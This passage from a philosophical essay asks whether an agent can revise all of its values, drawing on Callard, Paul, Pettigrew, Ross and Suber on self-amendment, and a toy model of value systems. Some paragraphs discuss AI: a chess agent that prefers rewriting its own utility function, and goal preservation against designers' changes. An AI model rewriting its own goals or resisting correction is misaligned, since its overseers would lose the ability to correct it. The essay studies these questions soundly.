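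Whether that is possible depends on how the method is related to progress. *Prospects for pure procedural moral progress* (2023) examines the idea that using a good moral method might itself be progress, as well as leading to it, and takes Kitcher's theory as a test case. In a lottery, no ticket deserves to win before the draw, so if the draw is fair, its result is fair. But a well-run court can still convict the wrong person, because whether the accused committed the crime doesn't depend on the trial. If Kitcher's method worked like a lottery, nobody could criticise it by pointing to a bad result, and it would be much closer to a fixed standard. If it works like a trial, bad results give people a reason to change it.

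Kitcher also discusses problems of false consciousness, in which people accept an arrangement that confines them. Many women once thought that public life was unsuitable for women and didn't complain of being shut out. It is harder to rely on people's existing standards here, because by those standards nothing is wrong. One remedy is to let some women try another life and see whether they want to go back. Their later approval isn't decisive by itself, so we would also want to know whether they had learned something they could explain to those who hadn't tried it.

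Thomas, in *Beyond the Hall of Mirrors*, thinks Kitcher remains closer to traditional ethics than to Dewey and should put more weight on habits and on changing the conditions people live in. Ruth's case fits this suggestion, since she started to doubt her views about foreigners after working beside refugees. If she had only discussed those views with people like herself, she might have gone years without noticing anything wrong with them.

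A society may solve one problem after another without making long-term progress. In *Reconstruction in Moral Philosophy?*, Braddock and Rosenberg (2012) doubt that societies are likely to make the long-term progress required by Kitcher's account in his earlier book, *The Ethical Project*. After the Civil War, for example, Southern states leased out prisoners, most of them Black, for forced labour. Abolition was still an improvement on slavery, but we can't infer where a society will be in two centuries from the fact that it is solving its present problems.

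The pragmatic view also implies that Ruth could correct one moral mistake after another because each of them hurt someone, without valuing improvement for its own sake. Similarly, a person who mends her roof whenever it leaks doesn't have to value mending roofs, and would be glad if it never leaked again. The second step of the relocation claim would be true of Ruth, since she judges each change by some standard, but she would have no growth value to preserve.

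However, this covers only the mistakes Ruth notices. She believes she is also making others, and if Kitcher is right about exclusion, these may be hard to notice because she isn't listening to the people they hurt. To find them, she has to keep listening when nothing seems wrong, so she would have a reason to protect that habit even if she cared about it only for the sake of those people.

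## Choosing to acquire values one does not yet hold

Dewey and Kitcher hold that people improve by dealing with what is already going wrong. But someone with no complaints may still want to care about something new. A student takes a music course because she hopes to love music that now bores her, and a couple who have never much liked children decide to raise one. They can't fully judge the change by their present values, because those values leave out much of what they hope to gain. If they are acting rationally, then an agent can aim at an improvement before fully having the standard by which it counts as an improvement. That would be a problem for the second step of the relocation claim, that a preference among changes needs a standard.

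### The student who wants to love music

Callard calls the effort to acquire a value one does not yet hold *aspiration*. Katsafanas (2019), in *Review of Agnes Callard, Aspiration*, gives the two music students in one of her examples the names Brad and Jane. Brad wants a good grade and would be happy to get it without learning to like music. Jane also wants a good grade, but she would refuse any shortcut that left her as indifferent to music as before. She can't explain, even to her own satisfaction, what she expects to get from the class. She promises herself chocolate for sitting through a symphony, which she wouldn't need to do if she already loved symphonies.

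In *The Problem of Self-Creation*, a chapter of her book *Aspiration*, Callard (2018) adapts an argument from the philosopher Galen Strawson to show why Jane is hard to explain. If Jane's love of music will follow from values she already has, she is only working out what she was already committed to, and she creates nothing new. If it won't, the change seems to come from luck or from other people's influence, so it isn't her own doing.

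Suppose Jane dislikes music but finds that she must learn to love it to keep her friends, and she decides to do so. If her friends matter more to her than avoiding music, she is acting on a ranking she already had. If they don't, giving up her friends would have been just as reasonable, and we still don't know why she chose music. She might have chosen on a whim, but then it would be luck if she ended up with a good value. We can also ask how she came to value her friends, and we face the same dilemma. If we keep going back, we reach Jane as a small child, when she was in no position to create any values.

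Deciding that she *ought* to love music doesn't help Jane. Callard imagines a woman who concludes that, as a feminist, she should care about a certain kind of political activism. The woman now believes that she isn't as she should be, but she still doesn't care about the activism.

The case of Marta, the villager who replaced all three of her original commitments, casts some doubt on the first half of the dilemma. Each change followed from commitments she held at the time, but her original code didn't contain equal concern for everyone, because she also learned facts that she couldn't have deduced from it. Callard makes a related point by contrasting the ship of Theseus, on which each new plank must match the old one, with Neurath's ship, which its sailors could turn from a rowboat into a warship without landing. But Marta's case doesn't explain Jane's, because Jane has no set of commitments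 that requires her to love music.

### A reason with two faces

Callard's answer begins with the fact that people can partly appreciate a value. Someone who happens to move to Osaka may eat so well that he becomes curious about food. Chance explains his curiosity, but not the years he then spends learning to cook and to taste small differences. He also doesn't need to derive a passion for food from a value he already held. He has an inkling that there is more to appreciate, and he works to appreciate it.

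Callard calls the reason for such work *proleptic*, meaning that it anticipates something the person doesn't yet fully grasp. When Jane listens to a symphony, one side of her reason is what she wants now, a grade and some chocolate. The other side reflects the person she is trying to become, who will listen because the music is worth hearing. Callard denies that these are two reasons added together. A music lover who also wanted a good grade would have both, but it would be odd for her to take an introductory class.

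Contrary to a common assumption, Callard thinks that when someone acquires a value, her later self sets the standard for her earlier one, because the earlier self knows less. Jane now knows less about music than she will later, so she looks up to the person she hopes to be and counts her own boredom as a failing by that person's standard. When someone resolves to stop smoking, by contrast, her earlier self sets a standard for her later self to meet. The philosopher Joseph Raz similarly compares taking on a new goal to making a promise, which gives the person reasons she didn't have before, but Callard thinks this is the wrong model for acquiring values.

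Callard escapes the dilemma by making the earlier self depend on the later one. Strawson's argument requires that the standards for one self depend on the standards for the other, and that the later self have some value that doesn't depend on the earlier self's values. These requirements conflict only if the later self depends on the earlier one, so on Callard's view Jane can acquire a new value without its being an accident. No cause has to work backwards in time. Jane's present wish makes her go to the concert, and her later love of music determines whether going was a good way to respond to that wish.

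One objection is that the music could guide Jane without any help from her future self. Callard replies that Jane pinches herself to stay awake, which is a sign of *not* appreciating music. We can see the pinching as a response to the value of music only if we see it as a step towards listening without pinching herself. This seems right as an account of what Jane is doing, but it doesn't show that the later Jane's judgment settles whether music is worth loving. If Ben set out to become tough, he could find a mentor and practise contempt until it came naturally, and the later Ben would approve. But his approval can't settle whether that sort of toughness is worth valuing, and he would have learned something only if it is.

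Katsafanas doubts that aspiration needs a special kind of reason. Katsafanas once hated running but liked being outdoors and having time to clear the mind. With practice, running became easier and offered pleasures that a beginner doesn't notice, such as a sense of control over one's own fatigue. The reasons to run were ordinary at every stage, and they grew stronger. Jane may likewise have an ordinary reason to take the class, since people she respects love music and she wants to understand why. She can't say much about what makes music valuable, but people often act with only a rough understanding of their goals.

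Callard resists this kind of account because it breaks Jane's effort into pieces. If we explain one evening by the chocolate and another by the teacher's approval, her love of music becomes an accidental result of those evenings. Yet she was trying to love music throughout, which is why she would refuse Brad's shortcut. Katsafanas can agree that she was trying and still treat the trying as an ordinary present desire. They disagree partly about how much someone must know about a value before she counts as acting for its sake.

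The disagreement between Katsafanas and Callard matters for the weak reading of the relocation claim, on which an agent always relies on some value that it doesn't question during a revision. If Katsafanas is right, Jane relies on her respect for people who love music, and the weak reading holds in its original form. If Callard is right, Jane relies on the very value she is trying to acquire, and she can't yet be sure that she wants it. Callard says that an aspirant's ignorance runs "all the way down". In this, Jane differs from someone refining a commitment she already has. A man planning an entertaining evening may not know whether he wants a party or a film, but he knows he wants to be entertained. Jane's value can still guide her while she doubts it, so the weak reading survives only if an agent can rely on a value while questioning it.

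### When an aspiration ends

Jane protects her aspiration while it lasts. Callard describes aspirants steeling themselves against television, video games and naps, whose pleasures are easier to understand than the one they are working towards. To that extent, Jane behaves as the relocation claim predicts. But if she succeeds, she will love music and no longer need the wish to become someone who does, so her growth value will end once she has made the one change it was aimed at.

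In Callard's discussion of kindness, someone trying to become kind may hurt a friend and then worry about her own progress when she should be thinking about her friend. Callard accepts that aspirants are more concerned with themselves than they should be, and that a person still aspiring to kindness can't be fully kind. If so, Ruth's wish to improve would get in the way of the goodness she wants, and she could finish improving only by ceasing to watch herself. Complete success would remove her wish to improve, which she is supposed to keep according to the relocation claim.

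Ruth may never reach that point, though, which is a problem for Callard. If Ruth at forty must look to herself at fifty for a standard, and Ruth at fifty must look to a still later self, the source of authority keeps moving into the future, much as Strawson's argument kept moving it into the past. Callard could reply that particular aspirations do end. Ruth may come to see properly why the suffering of foreigners matters, even if she goes on improving in other ways. That is a fair reply for each change, but it doesn't provide a single later self whose standard covers all of them.

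Katsafanas also points out that Callard's aspirants all have models to follow. Jane has a teacher who loves music, but someone who doubts a moral view that everyone around her shares might have nobody to imitate. Woolman had few people to copy when he decided that he shouldn't have written the bill of sale. Aspiration may therefore better explain how people acquire values that others already hold than how anyone comes to hold a value first.

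### Choosing in order to find out

The philosopher L. A. Paul starts from a sharper break between the earlier and the later self. In Paul's *Précis of “Transformative Experience”* (2019), Dracula offers you one chance to become a vampire. Your friends who have accepted say they love it, but that you can't understand why until you join them. Paul calls an experience *transformative* if it teaches you something you could learn only by having it and changes what you care about most. Her main real-life example is becoming a parent.

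Someone deciding whether to have a first child may want to compare what her life would be like with and without one, much as she could calculate the expected value of a bet. Paul argues that she can't assign a value to life as a parent, because only being a parent would teach her what it is like. Having the child may also change her so much that she would judge the result by different values.

Asking parents whether they are glad they had children would not give her an independent test of whether to have them if parenthood itself produced their approval. The same problem arises with the drug of permanent contentment. In her *Reply to Symposiasts* (2019), Paul observes that people who have had a frontal lobotomy seem very content afterwards, and nobody thinks this is a good reason to have one.

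Paul's solution is for a person to ask whether she wants to discover what being a parent is like and who she would become, rather than try to work out how good that life would be. She can rationally choose to become a parent if she wants this discovery, which Paul calls *revelation*, or refuse if she would rather keep her present life and self. Paul thinks this also makes the choice authentic, because she understands that she is deciding what kind of person to be.

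Many philosophers doubt that the original problem is so severe. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Transformative Experience* reports Elizabeth Harman's view that someone who has cared for a much younger sibling already has some idea of what parenthood is like. It also describes a mystery box that pleases everyone who looks inside. Looking is surely rational, even though nobody can describe what they saw. Paul answers that an authentic choice must be based on what the experience would be like for the chooser, not on other people's ratings.

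Bykvist (2019), in *Paul's Reconfiguration of Decision-Problems in the Light of Transformative Experiences*, accepts that curiosity is a good reason for tasting an unfamiliar fruit but finds it a frivolous reason for going to war or having a child. Paul responds that moral considerations count too, but that they often leave a choice open. An operation might give a man blind from birth the pleasure of watching a sunset with his family, but take away much of his skill at getting around. Moral considerations don't settle which he should prefer. Paul's answer works well for the operation but less well for parenthood, where another person will have to live with the results of one's curiosity.

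Bykvist's other objection is harder to meet. If the value of a revelation depends on how it feels to have it, a person who has never had this revelation doesn't know its value either. If she can estimate it from earlier discoveries, she can also estimate the value of parenthood from earlier experiences of love, responsibility and lost sleep, and she doesn't need to ask about revelation. Bykvist thinks it is simpler to say that people sometimes want to know what something is like. This wish is then an ordinary consideration that the person has to weigh against her career, morals and happiness.

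### Whether the wish for discovery is a growth value

A wish to discover what one will come to value is not yet a growth value, because it isn't a wish for *better* values. The National Humanities Center's description of Paul's *Transformative Experience* refers to experiencing one's preferences "in whatever way they may evolve". A person who wanted only this would have as much reason to try a transformation that made her cruel as one that made her kind, if both were equally new to her. Taking the drug of permanent contentment would be a discovery too. Callard complains that Paul gives us no way to value one revelation above another, and the problem is most obvious when someone must choose between two transformations, such as emigrating and entering a convent. Ruth would need some other value to decide which discoveries to seek.

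The wish doesn't have to stay fixed either. Someone might choose to have a child out of a desire for discovery and afterwards want a quiet life above all. Paul could still count the original choice as rational and authentic. Someone who valued discovery above all else would have a reason to protect her curiosity, since she would miss later discoveries without it, and the strong reading might then be true of her. But even she might be tempted to find out what life is like without curiosity. Paul's account doesn't require anyone to value discovery this much, because it treats a decision to stay the same as equally authentic.

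Callard thinks Paul makes the moment of decision too important. As Thomason's review of *Aspiration* explains, people considering parenthood usually imagine it, read about it and spend time with other people's children. The moment they decide is "embedded in a longer transformative journey". This makes the change more gradual, but it doesn't remove Paul's problem. By the time someone has learned to see the appeal of parenthood, her values have already started to change, and she can still ask whether she should let them.

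### Weighing past, present and future values

In *Choosing for Changing Selves*, Pettigrew (2018) says he has struggled for over a decade with whether to adopt a child. He values time with his friends, but he has watched some of them become parents and come to prefer time with their children. He proposes taking account of the values he has now, those he has had and those he will have. He rejects settling the matter with a higher-order utility function that ranks sets of values. In the Cardiff University essay on the book, he compares himself to a corporate entity whose members are his past, present and future selves.

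One of Pettigrew's examples is Aneri, who has to choose between training as a police officer and working in conservation. She now values directing her own work enough to find police work frustrating. But people's values tend to adapt to their jobs, and if she joins the police she will probably come to care more about conformity. Pettigrew would have her rate each career by a weighted average. If we leave out her past values, the formula is

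$$U(o) = w\,u_{\text{now}}(o) + (1-w)\,u_{\text{later}}(o)$$

where *o* is an outcome, $u_{\text{now}}$ is her present utility function, $u_{\text{later}}$ is the one she would have in that outcome, and *w* is the weight she gives to her present values. Suppose she now rates police work at 4 and conservation at 8. If she joined the police she would come to rate police work at 9, and if she took the conservation job her values would stay the same.

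| Weight on present values | Police work | Conservation | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 8 | Conservation |
| 0.5 | 6.5 | 8 | Conservation |
| 0.1 | 8.5 | 8 | Police work |

Police work scores higher only if *w* is below 0.2, so the formula doesn't help Aneri until she knows the weights. Past values make the problem harder. Another of Pettigrew's characters, Blandine, wanted for years to be a musician but has recently lost all interest and now wants to study physics. If she gave every year of her life equal weight, she might have to join a band even though she no longer wants to.

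The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports two objections by Paul to Pettigrew's approach. The first is that it treats a person's future selves like other people, as though she were being fair to members of a group, when she has to decide which of them to be. Pettigrew's comparison with a corporate entity suggests that he accepts this. The second is that the averages make sense only if we can compare different selves' numbers. If a 9 for the later Aneri meant no more satisfaction than a 6 does now, conservation would have the higher average whatever the weights were. Pettigrew has proposed a way to match the scales, but it is still unclear whether any such method works.

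### Where the weights come from

A University of Bristol description of Pettigrew's project compares the task to combining several climate scientists' judgements about future sea levels. We could give more weight to scientists whose past predictions were accurate. But Aneri's selves aren't predicting anything, and unless there are facts about which values are right, they have no record of accuracy to compare.

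She might instead give less weight to selves who are less like her. Derek Parfit defended caring less about one's distant future on roughly these grounds, a defence Pettigrew examines at length. But if likeness means having similar values, the rule discounts the selves that a great improvement would produce. Ruth at twenty would have given very little weight to her later self, who cares about foreigners. Giving all selves equal weight has the opposite fault, because it can favour any change that leaves a person pleased enough with herself.

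Whether the chess-playing agent rewrites its own utility function depends on how much weight it gives to its present and later values. Honest play was worth 6 to it and the rewrite 10 by the new function, and we can suppose that the rewrite was worth only 1 by the original one. With all the weight on its present values, the agent acts like Everitt and colleagues' realistic agent, and with all the weight on its later values, it acts like their hedonistic agent. It starts to prefer the rewrite when the weight on its present values falls below 4/9. *Aggregating Utilities for Corrigible AI*, a forum post, proposes Pettigrew's rule for machines so that they would judge actions by more than their present goals. The rule weakens the motive for goal preservation, but a machine that gave its later values enough weight would also accept some changes that its designers would regret.

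The AI researchers Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026) cite both Paul and Pettigrew in *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* to argue against holding people to the values they have now. In their simulations, each person has an AI assistant that keeps a running estimate of her values and pulls her back towards it. When this pull is strong and doesn't adjust, people adapt too slowly to a changing society. Pettigrew's view supports their argument better than Paul's does, since Paul also defends people who choose to stay as they are.

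Aneri could ask both her present self and the officer she might become how much weight her present values deserve. Suppose she now thinks they deserve 0.9, and the officer would say 0.4. She needs weights to combine these two opinions, which seems to start another regress, but the regress can end at a number that isn't arbitrary. If she gives 0.8 to her present opinion and 0.2 to the later one, the weighted average is 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.8, the same weight she gave her present opinion. She would still have to accept the rule of looking for such a number, and either self might think it a poor way to decide how to live.

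If Aneri did use one such rule for every decision in her life, a version of the strong reading would be true of her. She could give up any particular goal, but the same rule would guide every change. However, the rule wouldn't be a growth value, because it combines the values of all her selves regardless of which are better. To favour improvement, she would have to give more weight to the selves she considers wiser. Her decisions would then largely depend on her view of what makes someone wise, and she might come to think that she had been wrong about that too.

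## Whether a value can license its own revision

If Ruth can be wrong about what makes someone wise, she needs some way to judge her view of wisdom. According to the fourth step of the relocation claim, she judges changes to her standard by the standard itself. She might instead judge the standard by a second value, that value by a third, and so on without end. The first arrangement might leave all her values open to revision if a value can approve its own replacement, and the second might do so if an endless series of values makes sense.

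### An endless series of values

Some infinite regresses are harmless, though philosophers often treat a regress as a sign that a theory has gone wrong. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Infinite Regress Arguments* compares two that have the same structure. Every natural number has a successor, so there are infinitely many numbers, and few people find this worrying. If every event had an earlier event as its cause, there would be infinitely many past events. That is harder to accept, because we have good evidence that time began with the Big Bang and some reason to think that a finite period can't contain infinitely many events.

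A regress can also defeat one kind of explanation without defeating another. Suppose someone explains what it is for an apple to be red by saying that the apple is bound to the property of redness. We can then ask what it is for the apple to be *bound* to redness, and an answer of the same kind will raise the same question. A person who didn't understand the "is" in "the apple is red" will never learn it this way. But someone who only wants to know what makes such sentences true can reply that one fact about the apple makes every sentence in the series true.

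An endless series of values would be a problem if each value had to get its authority from the one above it. If Ruth asks her neighbour for a ladder, and each household hopes to borrow one from the next, she has no reason to expect a ladder, however long the street is. The series would also be useless if she had to settle every higher question before a lower one. She couldn't revise her view of foreigners until she had approved her method, or approve her method until she had approved her way of choosing methods, so she would never revise anything.

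Ruth only needs to be able to question any of her values when she has cause to, and to have something to judge it by when she does. She can revise her idea of fairness out of compassion without first deciding what might later lead her to revise her compassion. The series of values always continues, but she never has to go through all of it.

A human mind presumably can't hold infinitely many separate values, but Ruth wouldn't need them to raise a further question at every level. A general readiness to reconsider any of her values would be enough, just as someone who has learned to add can do endlessly many sums without having memorised the answers. Since she values this readiness, it is also one of the values she is ready to reconsider. The most believable version of the endless series is therefore a single value that applies to itself.

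### A clause that amends itself

Written constitutions usually contain a clause that sets out how to amend them, and people sometimes use this clause to amend the clause itself. The Danish jurist Alf Ross thought that this was logically impossible. Suber, in *Self-Application*, a chapter of a book on Ross's puzzle, explains why. Suppose that an amendment needs ratification by three-quarters of the states, and that three-quarters of the states ratify a new clause requiring a referendum instead. Ross treated legal change as a deduction, which in this case would be:

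1. An amendment is valid if and only if three-quarters of the states ratify it.
2. Three-quarters of the states have ratified the new clause.
3. Therefore the new clause is valid, which means that an amendment is valid if and only if voters approve it in a referendum.

The premises are consistent with each other, but the conclusion contradicts the first one, so the deduction is invalid. On Ross's view, the contradiction remains even if the two clauses are never in force at the same time, because the new clause gets its authority from the old one, which therefore has to stand as a premise.

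Ross also argued that a clause can't meaningfully refer to itself. As the philosopher Clark explains, Ross thought that partial self-reference was no better than total self-reference. With a sentence such as "This very statement is false", we never find out which claim is supposed to be false. H. L. A. Hart, the English legal philosopher, replied that we can understand a clause forbidding changes to a whole section, itself included, because it is also about the other clauses. Hart's reply works for growth values too. Ruth's wish to improve all her values, including this wish, is mostly about her other values, so it gives her something to do, which a wish to improve only itself would not.

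People amend these clauses quite often. Suber found that 47 of the 50 American states had done so and that no court had ever struck down such a change. To explain these cases, Ross supposed that every legal system contains an unwritten rule above its constitution. According to Suber's *The Inference and Acceptance Models of Legal Change*, this rule requires people to obey the authority that the amending clause sets up until it names a successor, then obey the successor until it names another, and so on indefinitely. The unwritten rule authorises each new clause, so no clause has to authorise its own replacement. But since nothing stands above the unwritten rule, nothing can authorise a change to it.

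Ross's theory is the legal version of the relocation claim. It holds that every written rule can be changed but that one unwritten rule never can. Suber (1990), in *The Paradox of Self-Amendment in American Constitutional Law*, calls the unwritten rule "ad hoc, fictitious, and unnecessary". Nobody enacted it, and the only reason to believe in it is that it removes a contradiction. Removing a contradiction might be a good reason to enact a rule, but it doesn't show that the rule already exists.

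Suber also rejects the assumption that every law must follow from earlier laws. If that were true, a legal system would need an infinite series of earlier laws, and legislators could only spell out what existing laws already implied. Callard faced a similar difficulty in explaining how Jane could come to love music, since a value that follows from her earlier values isn't new.

A constitution can even change completely without any self-amendment. If it contains two amending clauses, people can use each in turn to change the other, which Suber calls the see-saw method. Marta, the villager who replaced all her commitments, did something similar when she judged each commitment by the others.

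Suber's main answer to Ross, which builds on Hart's work, is that a law is valid because a country's people and officials accept it. Their acceptance is a fact about what they do, so no further rule has to authorise it. If they accept a new amending clause, the clause is valid even if a logician can find a contradiction in how they adopted it. They can also repeal a rule that forbids its own repeal, by deciding that an earlier generation had no power to bind them. Suber adds that such a rule may still last forever if nobody musters enough support to remove it.

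To show that Ruth's wish to improve is closed to revision, a defender of the relocation claim has to show that no reason could lead her to give it up. It is not enough that she has had the wish throughout her adult life and will probably have it until she dies. A value can last that long because its owner never had a good enough reason to drop it.

Acceptance might make a new standard Ruth's own, but it doesn't make the change an improvement, as the drug of permanent contentment shows.

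Ruth also has less need than Ross's legislators to accept a contradiction. If a club votes by simple majority in May to require a two-thirds majority from June, the two rules don't conflict because they apply to different months. Suber suspects in a footnote that a logic with dates could remove the contradiction this way. That solution still wouldn't fit Ross's model, because the new rule would remain valid after the rule that authorised it had gone. Laws often allow this. A marriage, for example, usually remains valid after parliament replaces the act under which the couple married. Values depend more on continuing support than laws do. If compassion were Ruth's only reason to be honest and she stopped being compassionate, she would need another reason to stay honest.

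### Preferences that include themselves

The philosopher Keith Lehrer uses self-inclusion to explain what makes a preference a person's own. In *Freedom, Preference and Autonomy* (1997), he holds that someone prefers an action autonomously if she has her whole structure of preferences about it because she prefers to have that structure. Suppose Ruth prefers to stay at home with her sick son and prefers to be the kind of person who would stay. Her preference for the whole structure is itself part of that structure, so no higher-level preference has to endorse it. In *Ultimate Freedom*, Lehrer calls such a self-including preference a "power preference" and treats it as the ultimate explanation of a choice.

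Presumably something explains why Ruth has the power preference, such as her mother's example, and we might think this is what really explains her choice. Lehrer (2020), in *Ultimate Preference and Explanation*, replies that explanations don't always carry over from one link in a chain to the next. A boulder rolling towards a hiker explains why she ducks, and her ducking explains why she survives, but the boulder doesn't explain her survival. Similarly, a power preference might explain a choice even though whatever explains the preference doesn't.

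Even if this is right, a loop can support almost anything. Ben, who picked up his wish for toughness from his friends, may prefer to be tough and also prefer the whole structure that preference belongs to. The loop also doesn't make a structure permanent. If Ruth has hers because she prefers to have it, a change in her preference would remove that support.

Robert Nozick applied a similar idea to principles in *Philosophical Explanations* (1981). A chain of explanations seems either to stop at something unexplained or to go on forever. Nozick suggested that it might end with a principle that falls under itself, which he called self-subsuming. If a principle implies that every principle with a certain feature is true, and it has that feature, then it also covers itself.

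Nozick thought that a free decision might also subsume itself. Someone torn between two courses may decide how much weight to give the reasons on each side and so adopt a policy that covers that same decision. If Ruth stays with her son instead of spending the year abroad, she might adopt a policy of putting her family's urgent needs first, and adopting it now is a way of putting them first. But if she goes, her decision could equally fall under a policy of putting strangers first.

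Nozick recognised that self-subsumption doesn't prove a principle true. The sentence "Every sentence with exactly eight words is true" has exactly eight words, so it applies to itself, but it is false. Likewise, a terrible value can meet its own standard.

A standard can also fail its own test. Suppose Ruth accepts a moral view only if most people in her town accept it. She surveys the town and finds that most people there think everyone should make up their own mind about morality. By her own standard, she ought to stop using that standard. She doesn't need a higher value to conclude this, and nothing in her standard gives her a motive to suppress the survey.

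This means that the fifth step of the relocation claim does not follow from the fourth alone. Ruth judges a change to her standard by that standard, as the fourth step requires. The fifth step, that she will resist losing the standard, follows only if the loss would be worse by that standard. Schmidhuber's self-rewriting machine, for example, would replace its test for rewrites if it could prove that another test would do better.

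### A small model of revision

A simple model helps show where repeated revision can lead. Suppose there are finitely many *value systems*, each a complete set of values that Ruth could hold. Each system has one successor, the system she would adopt after examining it. A system endorses itself if it is its own successor, meaning that she would keep it after examining it.

| System | What Ruth mainly cares about | Wish to improve? | Successor |
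|---|---|---|---|
| A | Her compatriots | Yes | B |
| B | Everyone equally | Yes | C |
| C | Everyone equally | No | C |
| D | Spontaneity | Yes | E |
| E | Self-discipline | Yes | D |

If Ruth starts with A, she comes to think that nationality doesn't matter and moves to B. She then notices that watching her own progress makes her less attentive to other people, so she moves to C, where she finds nothing to change. If she starts with D, she sees that her spontaneity lets her friends down and becomes disciplined. Then she sees that her discipline has made her cold towards them and becomes spontaneous again.

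Every path in a finite model ends in one of these two ways. With five systems, Ruth's starting point and her first five changes make six stages, so at least one system must occur twice. Since each system always has the same successor, whatever followed it the first time will follow it again. In symbols, if *f* is the rule and $v_k$ is the system Ruth holds after *k* changes, then

$$v_{k+1} = f(v_k), \quad\text{and if } v_i = v_j, \text{ then } v_{i+m} = v_{j+m} \text{ for every } m \geq 0.$$

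If the repeated system is its own successor, Ruth has reached a system that endorses itself. Otherwise she is in a cycle. Under some rules, no system endorses itself. If we chose the successor of each of the five systems at random from all five, the probability that none endorsed itself would be (4/5)⁵, or about 33 per cent.

The growth value disappears on the path from A. Like Callard's aspirant to kindness, Ruth does better once she stops watching herself, so her wish to improve gives her a reason to drop that wish. Unlike the agent in the earlier numerical example, she loses no bonus for later growth by dropping it.

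The cycle between D and E is possible only because Ruth uses different standards at different times. A single ranking couldn't guide both changes, because it would have to place E above D and D above E. An agent that moves only to systems ranked higher by one fixed standard can't return to a system it has left, so it must eventually stop if there are finitely many systems. Endless change therefore requires either a changing standard or infinitely many systems.

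With infinitely many systems, Ruth might never stop or repeat herself. Suppose we number all the possible values, and a person holds three at a time, dropping the lowest number and adding the next one at each change:

$$\{1,2,3\} \to \{2,3,4\} \to \{3,4,5\} \to \{4,5,6\} \to \cdots$$

The first four sets follow Marta's story, with answering insults as 1, obedience as 2 and family loyalty as 3. If she continued this way, no value would last more than three stages, and she would never return to one she had abandoned. An infinite set allows this kind of change but doesn't ensure it, since a different rule could lead her to a system that endorses itself.

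A brain or a computer can presumably store only finitely many value systems, but a person could keep revising her values all her life without having to repeat one. If Ruth's values consisted of answers to just 300 yes-or-no questions, there would be about 2 × 10⁹⁰ possible systems, far more than there are atoms in the observable universe.

The model also leaves out experience. Ruth might be content with a system for years and then abandon it after nursing her father. If events can affect which system comes next, a system that once met its own standards may stop meeting them. With finitely many systems, someone who kept changing systems forever would still have to return to at least one of them, but her changes needn't settle into a regular cycle.

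### Carroll's tortoise and the rule behind the changes

A defender of the relocation claim can reply that the rule for picking each successor never changes in the model. Marta may replace every value she has, but she always follows that rule, so perhaps the rule is her real fixed goal.

Lewis Carroll's dialogue *What the Tortoise Said to Achilles* (1895) helps to answer this question. The Tortoise accepts that things equal to the same thing are equal to each other, and that two sides of a certain triangle are equal to the same thing, but he doesn't yet accept that the two sides are equal to each other. Achilles asks him to grant that if the first two claims are true, the conclusion must be true. The Tortoise agrees and has Achilles write this down as a third premise, but then wants a fourth, that if all three claims are true, the conclusion must be true. Achilles writes that down too, and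 the list never ends.

One common lesson is that a rule of inference can't always be treated as another premise. At some point a person has to draw the conclusion, and adding premises won't make her do it if she has no tendency to reason from them. Values are similar. Suppose Ruth's compassion could correct her idea of fairness only if she also valued letting compassion correct fairness. She would then need another value to put that one into effect, and another after that. Some of her values must therefore move her to revise others without her needing a further value to let them.

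A *fixed disposition* is different from a *fixed value*. A fixed disposition is a way of changing that stays the same, whether or not the agent cares about it. Water, for example, always tends to run downhill, though it has no desires. A fixed value is something that the agent goes on caring about and would defend for its own sake.

The Tortoise shows that an agent can't hold all its dispositions as values. It may still value a particular one, as a woman who reasons carefully may also care about reasoning carefully. One test is to ask what Ruth would do if someone threatened to alter the rule. Suppose she holds B, and a neurologist offers to alter her so that her next change would take her back to A. She would refuse, because she cares about foreigners and doesn't want to stop. Now suppose the neurologist offers to alter only what would happen if she ever held D, which she won't reach from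 B. She would object to this too if preserving the whole rule were one of her goals, but she has no reason to object if she merely follows it.

Her first refusal also shows that an agent may protect a disposition as a means. In B, Ruth guards her way of revising because a different way would hurt people she cares about. If her values later changed and she stopped caring about them, she would lose this reason, so guarding her way of revising isn't the lasting goal that the relocation claim needs.

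If a stroke changed how Ruth revises her values, the defender could describe a larger rule that also covered strokes, and keep enlarging it until it consisted of the laws of nature. Those laws would stay the same through all her changes, but they would also have stayed the same if she had never wanted to improve. She couldn't act to prevent their loss, and most of them would have nothing to do with what she values.

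A machine's fixed dispositions still matter for prediction, even if the machine doesn't value them. If designers knew exactly how it would revise its values in every situation, they could work out which values it would end up with. Its way of revising might also be easier to change than a goal, since the machine would defend it only when its current goals gave it a reason to.

### What can be open at once

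A distinction Hart used for the power of parliaments also applies to growth values. A parliament with *continuing* power can make any law except one that permanently limits its own power, while one with *self-embracing* power can give its power away. The distinction has come up in arguments about whether the British Parliament can lawfully abolish the House of Lords, which would have to vote for its own abolition. Suber quotes Shakespeare's Richard II, who insists on taking off his own crown, as an example of a king who considers his power self-embracing.

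A growth value with continuing power would allow Ruth to revise everything except her wish to improve. The relocation claim describes her this way, and such an agent is coherent. But a growth value with self-embracing power is coherent too. It would allow her to conclude that the wish had become a mistake and to give it up, as she does when she moves from B to C.

A person's values can then all be open to revision, in the sense that she could give up any one of them for a reason she accepted at the time. As Watson argued, she can't disown them all at once, and she also can't require each to get its authority from a higher one. Neither limit requires any particular value to be permanent.

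Ruth can't be open to revising everything and also guarantee that her openness will last. Suppose she resolves that every value she holds, including this resolution, will lapse after ten years unless she finds fresh reasons to renew it. Constitutions sometimes contain provisions that expire, as when the amending clause of the United States Constitution protected the slave trade from amendment only until 1808. Ruth's resolution is coherent, but after ten years she may find no reason to renew it, and from then on she could keep her remaining values without ever reviewing them.

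If she doesn't apply the resolution to itself, she has a fixed value after all. She could instead ask her sister to challenge her whenever she stops listening to criticism. That would make it harder for her to close her mind by accident, but she might still hear her sister out and decide that she had questioned herself enough.

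## What people and language models do when they try to improve themselves

Psychologists have asked thousands of people what they would like to change about themselves, and AI researchers have recently let language models rewrite their own instructions. Studies like these can't prove the relocation claim, because a value that lasts may still be open to revision. But an agent that kept improving itself while retaining none of its values would be a counterexample, so the studies are worth checking for one.

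### What people want to change

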